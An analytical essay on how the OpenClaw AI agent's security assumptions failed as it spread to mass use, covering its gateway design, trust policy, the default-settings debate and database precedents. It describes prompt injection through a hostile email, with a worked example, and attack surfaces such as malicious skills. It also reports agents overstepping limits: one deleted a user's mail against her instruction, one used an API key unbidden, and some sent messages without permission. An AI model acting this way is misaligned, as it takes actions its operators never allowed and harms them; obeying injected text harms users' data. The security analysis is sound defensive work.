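# Threat Model Drift: When a Personal AI Tool Becomes a Mass Product Overnight

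## How a private assistant became software for the public

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that connects a large language model to a person's computer and accounts so that the model can read email, edit files, run commands and send messages. Its owner talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project. Less than three months later, it was one of the most-watched projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers keep their code, and strangers were running it on home computers and rented servers.

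A *threat model* is a description of what a system protects, from whom, and under what assumptions. In a large company it may be a long document, while in a hobby project it is often only what the developer has in mind. *Threat model drift* is the gap that opens when a tool's users, settings and attackers change but its security assumptions do not. This gap can open even if the program stays the same. Most products drift over years, but OpenClaw did much of its drifting within a few weeks, which makes the effect unusually easy to see.

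### Five names in ten weeks

The project changed its name so often that Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, ran a script over its history to recover the list. Willison (2026) extracted the first line of the README, the file that introduces a code repository, each time it changed. These lines also show how the project's purpose widened. On 24 November 2025 it was Warelay, a command-line relay for WhatsApp messages. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a WhatsApp gateway for AI agents, and five days later the line mentioned Telegram too. By 19 December the description was "Personal AI Assistant", and it stayed that way as the project became Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January.

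The name Clawdbot was a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different one. Steinberger chose to drop the replacement name three days later because it "never quite rolled off the tongue", as he wrote when announcing the final name, OpenClaw.

The surge in attention began in those same days, after a post about the project on the forum Hacker News in late January, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The technical publisher O'Reilly reports that the project gained 25,000 GitHub stars in one day, and Steinberger counted two million visitors in one week. Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, opened around the time of the Moltbot renaming and brought more attention.

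O'Reilly compares OpenClaw with AutoGPT, which gained users just as suddenly in April 2023 but lost them as its agents got stuck in loops and ran up bills. By 2026, the models behind such programs could chain tools together and recover from their own errors, which helps explain why OpenClaw succeeded after so many earlier agents had failed. Much of what OpenClaw can do, helpful or harmful, depends on models that other companies build and replace, so its capabilities and its security risks can grow without Steinberger writing any code.

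The first people to exploit the project's fame targeted its name. *OpenClaw lore*, the project's own jokey history, reports that bots seized its old X handle within seconds of the January renaming and used it to post a cryptocurrency wallet address. In the rush, Steinberger renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake, and bots took his old username within minutes. Scammers also set up fake profiles of a "Head of Engineering" to promote a token. None of this affected the software, but a project that had been one man's experiment in November now had professional scammers ready to exploit his mistakes.

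In mid-February Steinberger wrote that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw, which he called his "playground project", would move to a foundation. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the company would continue to support it as open source. Steinberger wrote that he next wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would take much more thought about how to do it safely. This implied that OpenClaw was not yet that agent, though many people had already installed it.

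### What the stars count

The dated figures available for estimating how many people use OpenClaw are mostly counts of GitHub stars. They come from Steinberger, the repository's page, Willison's posts tagged “openclaw” (2026), a separate note by Willison (2026), and Panto, a software vendor that keeps a page of OpenClaw statistics.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Forks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 January | over 100,000 | – | OpenClaw |
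| about 1 February | over 114,000 | – | Willison |
| 15 February | 196,000 | – | Willison |
| 2 March | 247,000 | 47,700 | repository page |
| 5 May | 369,000 | 76,000 | Panto |

After the first rush, the project's growth slowed from nearly 6,000 stars a day in the first half of February to about 3,400 a day in the second half, and to about 1,900 a day between early March and early May.

A GitHub star is only a bookmark, though, so star counts don't measure how many people use OpenClaw. Anyone with an account can add a star without downloading the program, and a person who tries it for an evening and deletes it has no reason to go back and remove the star. Star counts also leave out some users, since somebody who installs OpenClaw on a friend's advice may never have heard of GitHub. Forking, which copies the code to another account, takes a little more interest, but it too is something programmers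 do.

The stars measure attention, mainly among developers, and the number of users remains highly uncertain. *Agents Unleashed* reports "millions of installations" within days of the surge. *ClawdPwned*, a research paper on malicious add-ons, mentions "thousands of users" when the star count had already passed 141,000. These figures differ by roughly a factor of a thousand. In the summer of 2026, OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* put growth at 4.5 million new "claws" a week, without defining a claw. (Willison had noted in February that the word was becoming a general term for agents of this type.) That rate would add 234 million claws in a year, so the figure is very unlikely to represent new users.

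Internet scans give a firmer minimum. According to Panto, they had found about 40,000 installations that outsiders could reach. It is therefore safe to say that there were tens of thousands of installations, and there were probably hundreds of thousands or more, but any more exact figure is a guess.

The missing number matters less for security than one might expect, because attackers and researchers choose targets partly by fame, and they can also see the star count. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, argue that rapid adoption made the project a highly visible target in the same weeks that it lacked a mature process for handling reports of flaws.

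### One message, from arrival to action

Following a single request through the system helps show what an attacker would want. In an invented example, a mother tells her assistant on WhatsApp that the school has written about a museum trip and asks it to put the trip in the calendar.

The message arrives through a *channel*, OpenClaw's connection to one messaging service. Code for that channel checks the sender against a list of permitted contacts, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes it to the *gateway*, the central process, which runs all the time. The gateway holds the connections to every messaging service, queues incoming requests, and later passes commands to the tools that carry them out.

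Other programs, such as the control panel in a web browser, also connect to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* gives the gateway's default address as *loopback*, also called localhost, which programs on the same computer use to reach each other and which other machines normally cannot reach. The gateway can automatically approve a new connection from the same computer, but one over a network needs explicit approval from the *operator*, the person who installs, configures and commands the agent.

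Next the software gathers the text that the model will see. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to supply everything relevant each time. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* says this text includes OpenClaw's basic instructions, a set of background files, and the skills. *Memory* consists largely of plain text notes about the operator and earlier work, which the program reads back in from her disk, plus the record of past conversation.

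A *skill* is an add-on of instructions, and sometimes code, that teaches the agent a task, such as how to use a particular calendar program. Operators can write their own skills or install other people's from ClawHub, which OpenClaw's skills documentation describes as the project's public registry. When a skill is loaded, its text enters the model's context, and Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the system treats it as a source of instructions as trusted as the operator.

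OpenClaw then sends the whole package to the model. Unless the operator runs a model at home, the package goes to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so the slogan "your machine, your rules" applies to the agent and its files but not necessarily to the model that decides what the agent does. According to freeCodeCamp's guide to building an agent with OpenClaw, the model returns either a text reply or a *tool call*, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular settings. In this example, the model first requests a search of the mailbox. OpenClaw runs the search, adds the school's email to the context and calls the model again. The model now has the date, so it makes a second tool call to create the calendar entry. It then returns a short text reply, which the gateway sends to the mother's phone, and the software saves the exchange.

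When Willison asked his own installation to list its tools, the list included tools for reading and writing files, fetching web pages, controlling a browser and running shell commands. The shell is the text interface to an operating system, and a program can use it to do nearly anything the logged-in user can, such as copy photographs, install software or read saved passwords. An operator can confine the commands to a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach. Without one, the agent can reach anything her account can. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that, by default, commands run without asking her first. The agent can also work to a schedule, so it can run commands when nobody is at the screen.

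### When the email gives the orders

Partway through that sequence, the school's email entered the same stream of text as the mother's request, so the model had to infer from the content which words were instructions and which were just material to read. An email from someone else could have contained a line telling the assistant to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. The model might well have ignored that line, but it might also have complied, and OpenClaw would then have received an ordinary tool call to send mail.

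This is *prompt injection*, in which the model obeys text in a message, page or file as if its operator had written it. To take over a conventional program, an attacker generally has to find a mistake in the code. In an agent, the model's output "is itself a control signal", as Suwansathit and colleagues put it, so anyone who influences the text can influence the actions even when the code works as intended. Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry in his January announcement, and he advised people to use strong models and study the project's security advice.

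The agent was vulnerable to prompt injection from the day it first read something its operator had not written. In January, more people had reason to try such an attack, and there were more users to target.

### What the design took for granted

The early design rested on three assumptions, and for a developer at home each of them was sensible.

Steinberger built the assistant on the assumption that its operator means well and knows what he is doing. He was its author, its only user and its only likely victim. He had spent 13 years building a software company and could judge whether a shell command was safe by reading it. Asking him to confirm every action would have protected him only from himself, and it would have interrupted an assistant that he wanted to work on its own. He later stated in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the software "is built for one trusted person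 per agent".

It also treated the network around the gateway as private. The program began, in his words, on his Mac in Vienna. If the gateway listens only on loopback, only programs already running on that Mac can connect to it, and in most cases those programs could read his files anyway. Requiring a password for every connection would therefore have added little protection.

The original threat model also assumed that nobody writes hostile extensions. A developer is right to treat skills as trusted instructions when they are text files he wrote himself, or got from friends and read through. Malicious skills need a place where strangers can publish them and others can install them without reading them, which a private folder doesn't provide.

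Even within a small group, the assistant could expose private information. *OpenClaw lore* records that on 3 December 2025 the agent listed the contents of Steinberger's entire home directory in a group chat. He teased it about the lapse, and the episode became an inside joke. But a malicious member of the chat could have used the file names to decide what to steal. The tool's security assumptions held because Steinberger was among people he could trust.

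### The same program in other hands

Now leave the code alone and change only who runs it, where, and who is watching.

The first change is that less expert people start using the software. The foundation boasted in its announcement that many of OpenClaw's users had never written a line of code before. These users don't understand shell commands, and they scroll past warnings in the documentation. Expertise would not have prevented every problem, either. On 23 February Willison quoted a user, Summer Yue, who had told her agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits, and her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting her mail, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to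 run to the computer. She had learned to trust the agent on a small inbox, and it failed on a larger one without an attacker or a new version of the software.

Steinberger's announcement in January also invited people to try new kinds of installation, on a "laptop, homelab, or VPS". A VPS, or virtual private server, is a rented machine in a data centre that normally has an address on the public internet. An operator who opens the gateway to the outside there, perhaps just to reach it from work, removes the protection of a private network without editing any code.

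Offices are another new setting for the tool. In Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, an analyst describes it as "magical" for individual enthusiasts but terrifying under a company's threat model. Both judgements seem fair. An employee's agent has access that belongs partly to the employer, and it reads messages from customers and suppliers whom the operator never chose to trust.

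The January release included 34 security-related changes, but it also added a plugin for Twitch, the live-streaming service, where a channel's chat may be full of people the operator does not know. OpenClaw's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, from August, describes an easier installation and shared sessions for a family or a team. So the project closed some of the gap, but it also invited more people in by making the program easier to adopt and share. Fame also both helped and hurt security. Steinberger argues that OpenClaw "got safer quickly, in public" because it is open, and he has a point, since more flaws are found and reported when more strangers look at the code. He also calls each publicly catalogued flaw in OpenClaw a "career trophy" for whoever finds it, but researchers who want that recognition are not the only people looking, and others may want to exploit the flaws they find.

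Attackers want whatever the agents hold. *ClawdPwned* lists credit card numbers, the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and access to social media accounts among the things a malicious skill could take. Any one person's agent might have held these in December, but attackers had no reason to go looking for it then.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of users make a dangerous mistake, such as opening the gateway to the internet. Among 1,000 users, that gives 10 targets scattered across the internet, and hardly anyone would write a program to find them. Among a million users, the same 1% gives 10,000 targets, which gives attackers a reason to write one.

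Suppose also that an automated attack earns $20 from each target it reaches and costs $5,000 to build, regardless of how many machines its scanner finds. With *N* users, a mistake rate *p*, a gain *v* per target and a fixed cost *C*, the attack is profitable when *N* × *p* × *v* is greater than *C*. At a 1% mistake rate, it brings in $200 at 1,000 users, breaks even at 25,000 and brings in $200,000 at a million. The attack becomes profitable because the number of users grows, even though they are no more careless and the program has no new flaw.

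The actual harm could be smaller or larger than this. Attackers will not reach every vulnerable machine, and they compete with one another for those they do reach. But the mistake rate probably rises as a tool spreads from programmers to everyone else, and an attacker who publishes a malicious skill does not have to search for victims, because they come to the registry themselves. Better instructions and safer settings would lower the rate, but it would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand for a million users to include only the original ten targets.

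## The case that the person who runs the agent is responsible

The programmers who maintain OpenClaw think keeping that mistake rate down is mainly the operator's job. The operator decides whether to install the agent, which accounts to connect and who may send it messages, and the maintainers never see those decisions. On this view, the strangers who used a home experiment in new settings were responsible for checking that its assumptions still held.

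### Whom the tool was for

The people behind OpenClaw told much of the public not to use it. In a February interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger recalled newcomers on the project's Discord server asking him what a terminal was (the window where people type shell commands). He told them "if you're asking me those questions, you shouldn't use it" and suggested waiting until the project had sorted out more of its security, but they installed it anyway. SpaceDaily also reported that he advised non-experts to avoid the tool entirely.

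A leading maintainer known as Shadow was blunter. In a Discord message quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* (2026), Shadow told anyone who could not understand how to run a command line that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely" and that, for the time being, it "isn't a tool that should be used by the general public". The command line is a sensible test because the agent does much of its work through shell commands, and someone who cannot read them has little chance of checking what it has done.

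The installer carried a similar warning, which a post on a Chinese site for programmers, *OpenClaw Security warning(AI解释)*, reproduces. It described OpenClaw as a "hobby project and still in beta". According to the warning, people who are not comfortable with basic security should not run OpenClaw, and should get experienced help before enabling tools or opening it to the internet. In a vision statement from mid-February, the maintainers explained that they kept setup in the terminal so that users would see the questions about permissions at the start, and that they did not want convenient wrappers that hid those decisions (OpenClaw, 2026).

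A terminal is a weak filter, though, since anyone can paste in a command from a tutorial. Steinberger was also somewhat pleased by the people who got past it. TBPN Digest's *Peter Steinberger built MoltBot for fun, not for money* (2026), an interview summary that gets some dates wrong, reports his story of a design agency owner in Indiana who could not code and managed 25 internal web services by chatting with the agent on Telegram. In the same interview, he said he had built the tool for one-on-one use by trusted people and that it was not a finished product for companies.

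### The trust model of February 2026

A *trust boundary* separates the people and programs a system trusts from those whose requests it has to check. OpenClaw's maintainers described its trust boundary in two documents: *Security* (2026), a long guide for operators, and *Security Policy*, which tells researchers what to report.

The main rule is one trusted operator per gateway. Anyone who gets past the gateway's login counts as that operator and can read every conversation on it and send commands to the devices connected to it. If two people share a gateway and one reads the other's chats, the software is working as intended. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. The maintainers made this rule prominent rather late, a month into the rush of new users. OpenClaw's guide of 26 February opens with a warning about it, but the version from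 five days earlier opened with instructions for running a security check.

OpenClaw's trust boundary also includes plugins, which are extensions that run as part of the gateway process. Installing a plugin gives it the same full trust as any other code on the computer. Showing that a malicious plugin can read private files therefore doesn't demonstrate a flaw, because every plugin can do that. It would be a flaw if the plugin bypassed a check, for example by loading without permission.

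Since 30 January, the day of the final renaming, OpenClaw's policy has listed exposure to the public internet and any use that the documentation advises against as out of scope. The maintainers intend the web interface for local use only and say they have not hardened it for the public internet. For remote access, they recommend an encrypted tunnel or a private network. But the program does not prevent operators from exposing the interface, because the maintainers want to keep it flexible.

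Finally, the sandbox is off by default, so commands run directly on the computer that hosts the gateway, with all the access of the operator's account. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, points out that this access includes the keys and login tokens OpenClaw stores, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets those too.

OpenClaw's current documentation nevertheless describes the defaults as conservative, and they are conservative about who can give orders. On an ordinary installation the gateway listens only on loopback, and on most channels a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the operator has to approve the code. The maintainers call this "access control before intelligence", which means deciding who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming that the model can be manipulated whatever one does. Once an order reaches the agent,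 the defaults place few limits on what the agent can do with it. They would protect the mother in the earlier example from a stranger who texted her assistant, but the school's email would still reach the model.

### Findings that the project does not count as flaws

The February guide has a list headed "Not vulnerabilities by design". It covers six kinds of report that the maintainers usually close without action, unless the reporter can show that a real boundary failed:

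- prompt injection that does not also get past a login, a policy or a sandbox
- attacks that require hostile people to share one machine or configuration
- an operator's ordinary access to session lists and chat history on a shared gateway
- weaknesses that matter only on a network, in a gateway that listens only on localhost
- missing signature checks on a route for Discord messages that the code does not contain
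- missing permission checks between users, where the reporter has mistaken a session key for a password

The localhost item is the easiest to defend. Automatic scanners often flag web servers that don't send the HSTS header, which tells browsers to use only encrypted connections to a site. The header protects against somebody on the network between the browser and the server, and nobody can be there when both are on the same computer. If an operator puts the gateway behind a public web address, the header matters, and the guide explains where to set it.

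A session key is a label the gateway uses to match a message to its conversation. On a website with many customers, it would be a serious flaw if one customer could change a label in a request and receive another's data. In OpenClaw, anyone who can send that request has already logged in as the operator, who is entitled to see every conversation, so changing the label gains them nothing. This reasoning is sound if the gateway has one operator, but if a company has given 20 employees the same login, a report that changing the label exposes other conversations is a real warning.

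Prompt injection is the hardest case. The maintainers state in the policy that the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that nothing in the system should depend on its judgement. They expect it to follow hostile text sometimes, and no patch to OpenClaw's own code can stop that. If each new trick email counted as a vulnerability, they would receive endless reports that they could never resolve. They can, however, fix cases where injected text gets the agent to do something that a setting should have blocked, such as escaping from a sandbox.

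But if the sandbox is off and commands need no approval, there may be no boundary left for the injection to cross. An email could get the agent to send out a folder of tax records and still not count as a vulnerability under this policy. The rule is coherent as a way to sort bug reports, and Steinberger has described the policy that way, writing in OpenClaw's account of its security work that the project needed a triage tool, "not a magical sandbox". An operator whose setup produces no valid reports may still be unsafe.

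OpenClaw's later version of the list has ten items, several of them about newer features. An accompanying note describes running commands without asking as "intentional UX" (user experience).

### Why the operator should carry the risk

The maintainers' argument begins with the fact that OpenClaw is free. OpenClaw's policy calls it a "labor of love" with no budget to pay for bug reports. Anyone can read the code, change it or decline to use it. Steinberger earns nothing from an extra installation, so if every download added to his duties, success would leave him with large obligations to strangers. A programmer who expected that would do better to keep a useful experiment private, and everyone who could have used it safely would lose out.

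Operators also get written warnings of the risks, often at the point where they take them. The February guide lists 20 settings whose names include the word "dangerously", such as the one that turns off the check on which device is connecting. An operator has to type that word into a file to use one of these settings, so it would be hard for her to say later that nobody had warned her. The guide also introduces the `openclaw security audit` command, which lists an installation's risky settings.

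Another argument is that a safer agent would be less useful. Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenClaw is not much different from a coding agent with its permission prompts switched off. He said every engineer he knew ran agents that way because it was the only way to get things to work. In a talk some weeks later, summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, he named three abilities that are risky in combination: reading private data, taking in untrusted content and communicating with the outside. Any useful assistant needs all three, so removing one would make the agent safer but unable to do its job. The one that books the museum trip has to read the mailbox, which contains other people's text, and be able to reply.

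The last part of the argument is that no author can foresee every use. TBPN Digest retells a story from the project's first weeks, when Steinberger sent his agent a voice message although he had never built voice support. The agent converted the audio file, found a key for OpenAI's services on his computer, used it to have the recording transcribed, and answered. If his own program could surprise Steinberger on his own machine, he can hardly predict what it will do for a stranger. The operator at least knows what is on her computer, which chats the agent has joined and what she would most hate to lose. She can also easily prevent many problems by leaving an account disconnected or giving the agent a separate computer.

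This seems right about accounts and computers, and it is the best part of the maintainers' case. The voice message supports their case less well, because the agent used a key that nobody had told it to use. Steinberger was both the operator and the author that day, and he did not expect it. Operators know more than the author about their own machines, but they may not know more about what the agent will do on them.

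### What the documents ask of her

The argument works only if operators can follow the documents' instructions. The February guide was 58 kilobytes long, or roughly 9,000 words. Its table of the audit command's most likely findings has 31 entries, and the command can repair four of them automatically. The operator has to deal with the other 27, and has to understand terms such as reverse proxy, loopback binding and container namespace.

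Most operators would never meet most of these, because many apply only to unusual setups. Someone who runs the agent on a laptop with the default settings might see just a few warnings. But some settings would mislead even a careful reader. The setting that tells OpenClaw where to run commands defaults to "sandbox", but the sandbox itself is off by default, and commands then run on the host. An operator who saw "sandbox" in her configuration could reasonably believe that she had one. Another setting takes a list of forbidden commands but matches only exact command names, so a pattern meant to block dangerous text inside a command blocks nothing. The audit checks for both problems, which suggests that the maintainers expected people to make these mistakes.

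Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly warned in Fortune (2026) that people who set permissions badly could give OpenClaw more authority than they realise. Anyone who does so has not really accepted the risk, even if the documentation describes it.

The guide offers a "hardened baseline" that an operator can copy and paste in a minute. It keeps the gateway local and makes strangers go through pairing. It also switches off the tools for running commands, reading files and automating tasks, which are much of the reason people install OpenClaw. The maintainers suggest turning tools back on selectively, for agents the operator trusts. That is good advice, but choosing which tools to restore takes the kind of knowledge that Shadow's warning was about.

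### What users reported

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) of York University in Canada studied how operators fared with OpenClaw. They gathered more than 25,000 posts, written between January and July, from 13 Reddit forums related to OpenClaw. Two language models picked out 1,218 that might concern security, and the researchers read those by hand and kept 162. They also examined 358 security-labelled issues in OpenClaw's GitHub repository and kept the 180 that described a concrete problem.

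They then labelled each report using a standard public catalogue of software weaknesses, sometimes giving one report several labels. This produced 521 labels of 59 types. Access failures were the largest group, with 184 labels, or 35.3%. The group includes exposed gateways and weak logins, but also agents that did more than their operators meant to allow. One user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it was sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Exposure of sensitive data accounted for 18.4% of the labels, injection for 16.7%, and unsafe execution, such as malicious skills, for 11.7%.

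People reported these concerns, but the researchers did not confirm that any of them was an exploitable flaw. The counts also don't measure how common insecure installations are, since most people whose agent works badly or leaks quietly will never post about it. The filters may have missed some relevant posts too. The researchers checked 500 posts that at least one filter had rejected and found no mistakes, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, they would have missed over 140 of the roughly 24,000 discarded posts, nearly as many as they kept. They treat their counts as a minimum.

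The access group mixes careless settings with permissive defaults and faults in the code, so its 35.3% is not the share of trouble that operators cause. The split between the two sources is somewhat more informative. Reddit users mostly described how an installation had gone wrong, and their posts produced 329 of the labels. The other 192 came from GitHub, where people mostly described faults in the program. So more than a third of the labels came from the source where operators' settings were less likely to be the cause. Operators could not have prevented many of those problems by reading the documentation more carefully.

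The team also collected the advice that Reddit users gave one another, 543 suggestions in all, and sorted it into seven groups.

| Kind of advice | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | 27% | Give the agent its own GitHub key that can only propose changes |
| Isolate the agent | 17% | Run it in a container with read-only permissions |
| Monitor it | 14% | Keep a trace of what it actually did |
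| Distrust extensions | 12% | Write your own skills |
| Protect credentials | 10% | Keep real passwords out of experiments |
| Keep a human in control | 10% | Have it ask before making changes |
| Restrict the network | 10% | Keep the gateway off the public internet |

All of this is work for the operator, and much of it matches the project's own guide. Akhond and colleagues infer that users are making up for safeguards the software lacks, and conclude that protection should be part of the agent, "not left to users". A maintainer could conclude from the same table that ordinary users understand the precautions well enough to teach them. The study does not record whether anyone took the advice, so it cannot settle the question. Akhond and colleagues' reading is probably closer to the truth, since people who discuss security on a forum about OpenClaw are likely to be more careful than those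 who installed it and never looked into its security.

### The threats that a single user never meets

Steinberger also argues that much of the alarm concerns situations most users are not in. He wrote in OpenClaw's account that most of the hardening work "targets multi-user threats most users never hit". Some of it took features away from people whose single-machine setup had been fine. He responded similarly to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Another example, from AI Engineer's notes on his talk, is a flaw with the maximum severity score that depended on a device having reduced permissions. According to Steinberger, hardly anyone uses that arrangement, because most people have either full access to the gateway or none.

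He is right about a large class of reports. A person who runs an agent on her laptop, and is the only one who talks to it, has no hostile colleague who could steal her session key. When the maintainers set out their case in OpenClaw's documentation in August, they still described the default installation as an assistant for a single trusted operator, although they also supported teams whose members trust one another by then. Sandboxing and approval prompts were still off by default, and the maintainers wrote that "hardening is deliberate configuration".

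Some of the problems in the York study can occur with only one user. One person reported that the agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for, in six hours. A single user who lets the agent read her email is also exposed to everyone who has her address. Steinberger said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. He said people had tried it on his own public bot and it laughed at them, but he accepted that attacks on the best models were still possible.

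An operator can therefore follow most of the rules by using a private network, choosing a strong model and sharing the gateway with nobody, and still have an agent that reads text from strangers and can run commands on her computer without her approval. She can turn on the sandbox to limit the damage, but only if she knows it is off.

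## The case that the project is responsible for predictable use

The maintainers could have turned the sandbox on by default, so that even an operator who had never heard of a sandbox would have had one. If safety is the operator's job, each of perhaps hundreds of thousands of people has to find a warning, understand it and act on it. A few maintainers, who already know what the setting does, can change the default once for all of them.

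OpenClaw's written rule of one trusted operator per gateway is clear enough, but it protects only the people who read it. Somebody who installed the agent from a video tutorial may never see the rule, and an attacker has no reason to respect it. Most people also keep a program's default settings, because changing them takes effort or because they assume the author chose sensibly. The author is therefore in effect choosing the settings for those users.

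This argument covers only mistakes the author could foresee. In November 2025 Steinberger had no crowd of users to consider. By late February the maintainers had warned beginners away and built an audit command for risky settings, so they knew who was arriving and what mistakes they would make. Nobody could fairly blame the maintainers for failing to predict something like the transcribed voice message, but they could much more easily predict that a beginner would leave the sandbox off.

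### Secure by default

Security agencies call the remedy *secure by default*, meaning that a product should be reasonably safe before the customer changes anything. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other US and foreign agencies, urged manufacturers to protect users "out-of-the-box" at no extra charge. In a blog post the following week, CISA quoted the US national cybersecurity strategy's statement that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

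CISA and its partners also asked manufacturers to shorten their hardening guides, the manuals that tell customers how to make a product safe. They preferred "loosening guides", which start from a safe product and explain the risks of relaxing each setting. OpenClaw's February guide took the opposite approach to the agent's tools, letting the agent run commands from the start and giving operators who wanted less a hardened baseline to paste in. Under the agencies' approach, people would install that baseline, and the guide would explain the danger of switching each tool back on.

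However, the agencies were writing for companies that make and sell technology, and "no extra charge" means little for a project that charges nothing. Their advice is also voluntary, although Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the campaign as a precursor to making software manufacturers liable for flaws. The EU has since made a similar principle binding on many manufacturers. The US strategy said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component that a company builds into a commercial product.

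OpenClaw fits neither description well. Steinberger sells nothing, but people install OpenClaw directly, so there is often no company between him and the user that could finish making it safe. The reasoning behind the principle still applies when software is free, because whoever sets the default can prevent more mistakes, with less effort, than the people who receive it. The lack of a price matters more for how much work one can demand of volunteers. Choosing a safer setting is a modest request, whereas guaranteeing years of support would be a large one.

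A default's effect depends on how many people change it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of a million users ever change a certain setting. If the default is dangerous, 950,000 people keep it, whereas if it is safe, at most 50,000 switch to the dangerous option. The attacker in the earlier example needed only 250 reachable targets to cover his costs, so a safe default can protect most users without making the attack unprofitable.

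### Redis and the people who deleted the line

Redis is a database that keeps data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, described its threat model in November 2015. Redis trusted every client that could connect to it, so whoever ran it had to block outside access. He estimated that 99.99% of uses took place in a protected environment, so extra security would add complexity for the sake of the other 0.01%.

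That estimate was about what people needed, and it left out those who exposed a server by accident. Sanfilippo admitted in the same post that there were a lot of them, despite the instructions on the project's security page. If the program started without a configuration file, it accepted connections on every network address the computer had. He had restricted the sample configuration file to loopback but left this default in place because he did not want to annoy developers. He said he was biased towards users who knew what they were doing, "because RTFM", a rude abbreviation for "read the manual".

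To make his point, Sanfilippo broke into his own laptop through an unprotected Redis server and published the method. Attackers soon used it on other people's machines. In *3 Critical Points about Security*, a post on the Redis company's blog, Haber (2015) thought the publication had very likely led to the rise in reported breaches that December, though he argued that the rise had much older causes.

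Sanfilippo doubted that a loopback default would fix this. He expected people to find that they could not connect from another machine, delete the line that restricted the address, and restart. In Redis 3.2 he added a feature called *protected mode*. The server still listens on every address, but it refuses connections from other machines if the operator has set neither a password nor a specific address. It replies with a message that explains why it refused the connection, what the risk is, and how to fix it. Unlike a security page, this warning reaches people while they are trying to do the risky thing. The Redis documentation still describes protected mode as a response to the many users who fail to protect their servers.

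In 2018 Sanfilippo, again writing as antirez, looked at how well protected mode had worked. The security firm Incapsula had just reported that 75% of the Redis servers left open on the internet were infected. Attackers had mostly ignored such servers earlier, but could now make money by mining cryptocurrency on them. When Sanfilippo searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, most of the servers he found returned the refusal message. This is good evidence for the new default, because somebody had left each of those servers reachable and protected mode was keeping it safe.

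He then asked Shodan to sort the open servers by version. "Tons" were running Redis 4.0, which has protected mode, though fewer than were running 3.0. This comparison is weak evidence of how much protected mode helped, since fewer people may have been using 4.0. He also learned that some ready-made virtual machine images came with an installation script that switched protected mode off, so people who rented a server with such an image got an open database without choosing to. Sanfilippo concluded that a safe default that users can easily disable reduces incidents but does not make them rare.

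Later counts support him. In 2020 the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 Redis servers in the cloud with neither a password nor encryption. In October 2025 the cloud security firm Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers reachable from the internet, about 60,000 of them without a password. The problem therefore persisted more than nine years after Redis introduced protected mode, though the two companies counted in different ways, so their figures don't show whether it grew. One likely reason it persisted is that the official container image, a ready-to-run package of Redis, comes with protected mode off so that other containers can connect to it.

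Sanfilippo himself came to see some exposure as inevitable. For Redis 6 he planned user accounts with limited permissions, to make it harder for an intruder to take over the rest of the computer. A sandbox similarly limits the harm an agent can do to the rest of the computer after a hostile instruction has reached it.

### MongoDB and Zoom

MongoDB, another database, went through much the same sequence. Its official Linux packages had listened only on localhost since 2014, but copies downloaded in other ways accepted connections from any address without a password. In January 2017 extortionists wiped tens of thousands of open MongoDB databases and left ransom notes in their place. Version 3.6, released late that year, made localhost the default for every copy. Even so, the news site ZDNet reported in July 2020 that one attacker had left ransom notes on about 22,900 MongoDB databases with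 no password. Some were presumably old installations that nobody had upgraded, and others were newer versions that their owners had opened to outside connections. The new default could have helped only the second group, and the total doesn't show how many databases were in each.

The video-meeting service Zoom grew at a speed closer to OpenClaw's. It went from about 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Its chief executive, Eric Yuan, told users on 1 April that the company had built the product mainly for large organisations with their own IT staff and had not foreseen that everyone would start working, studying and socialising on it within weeks. Many teachers and families did not set a password for each meeting, as an IT department would have, and strangers joined to shout abuse or show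 pornography, which became known as Zoombombing.

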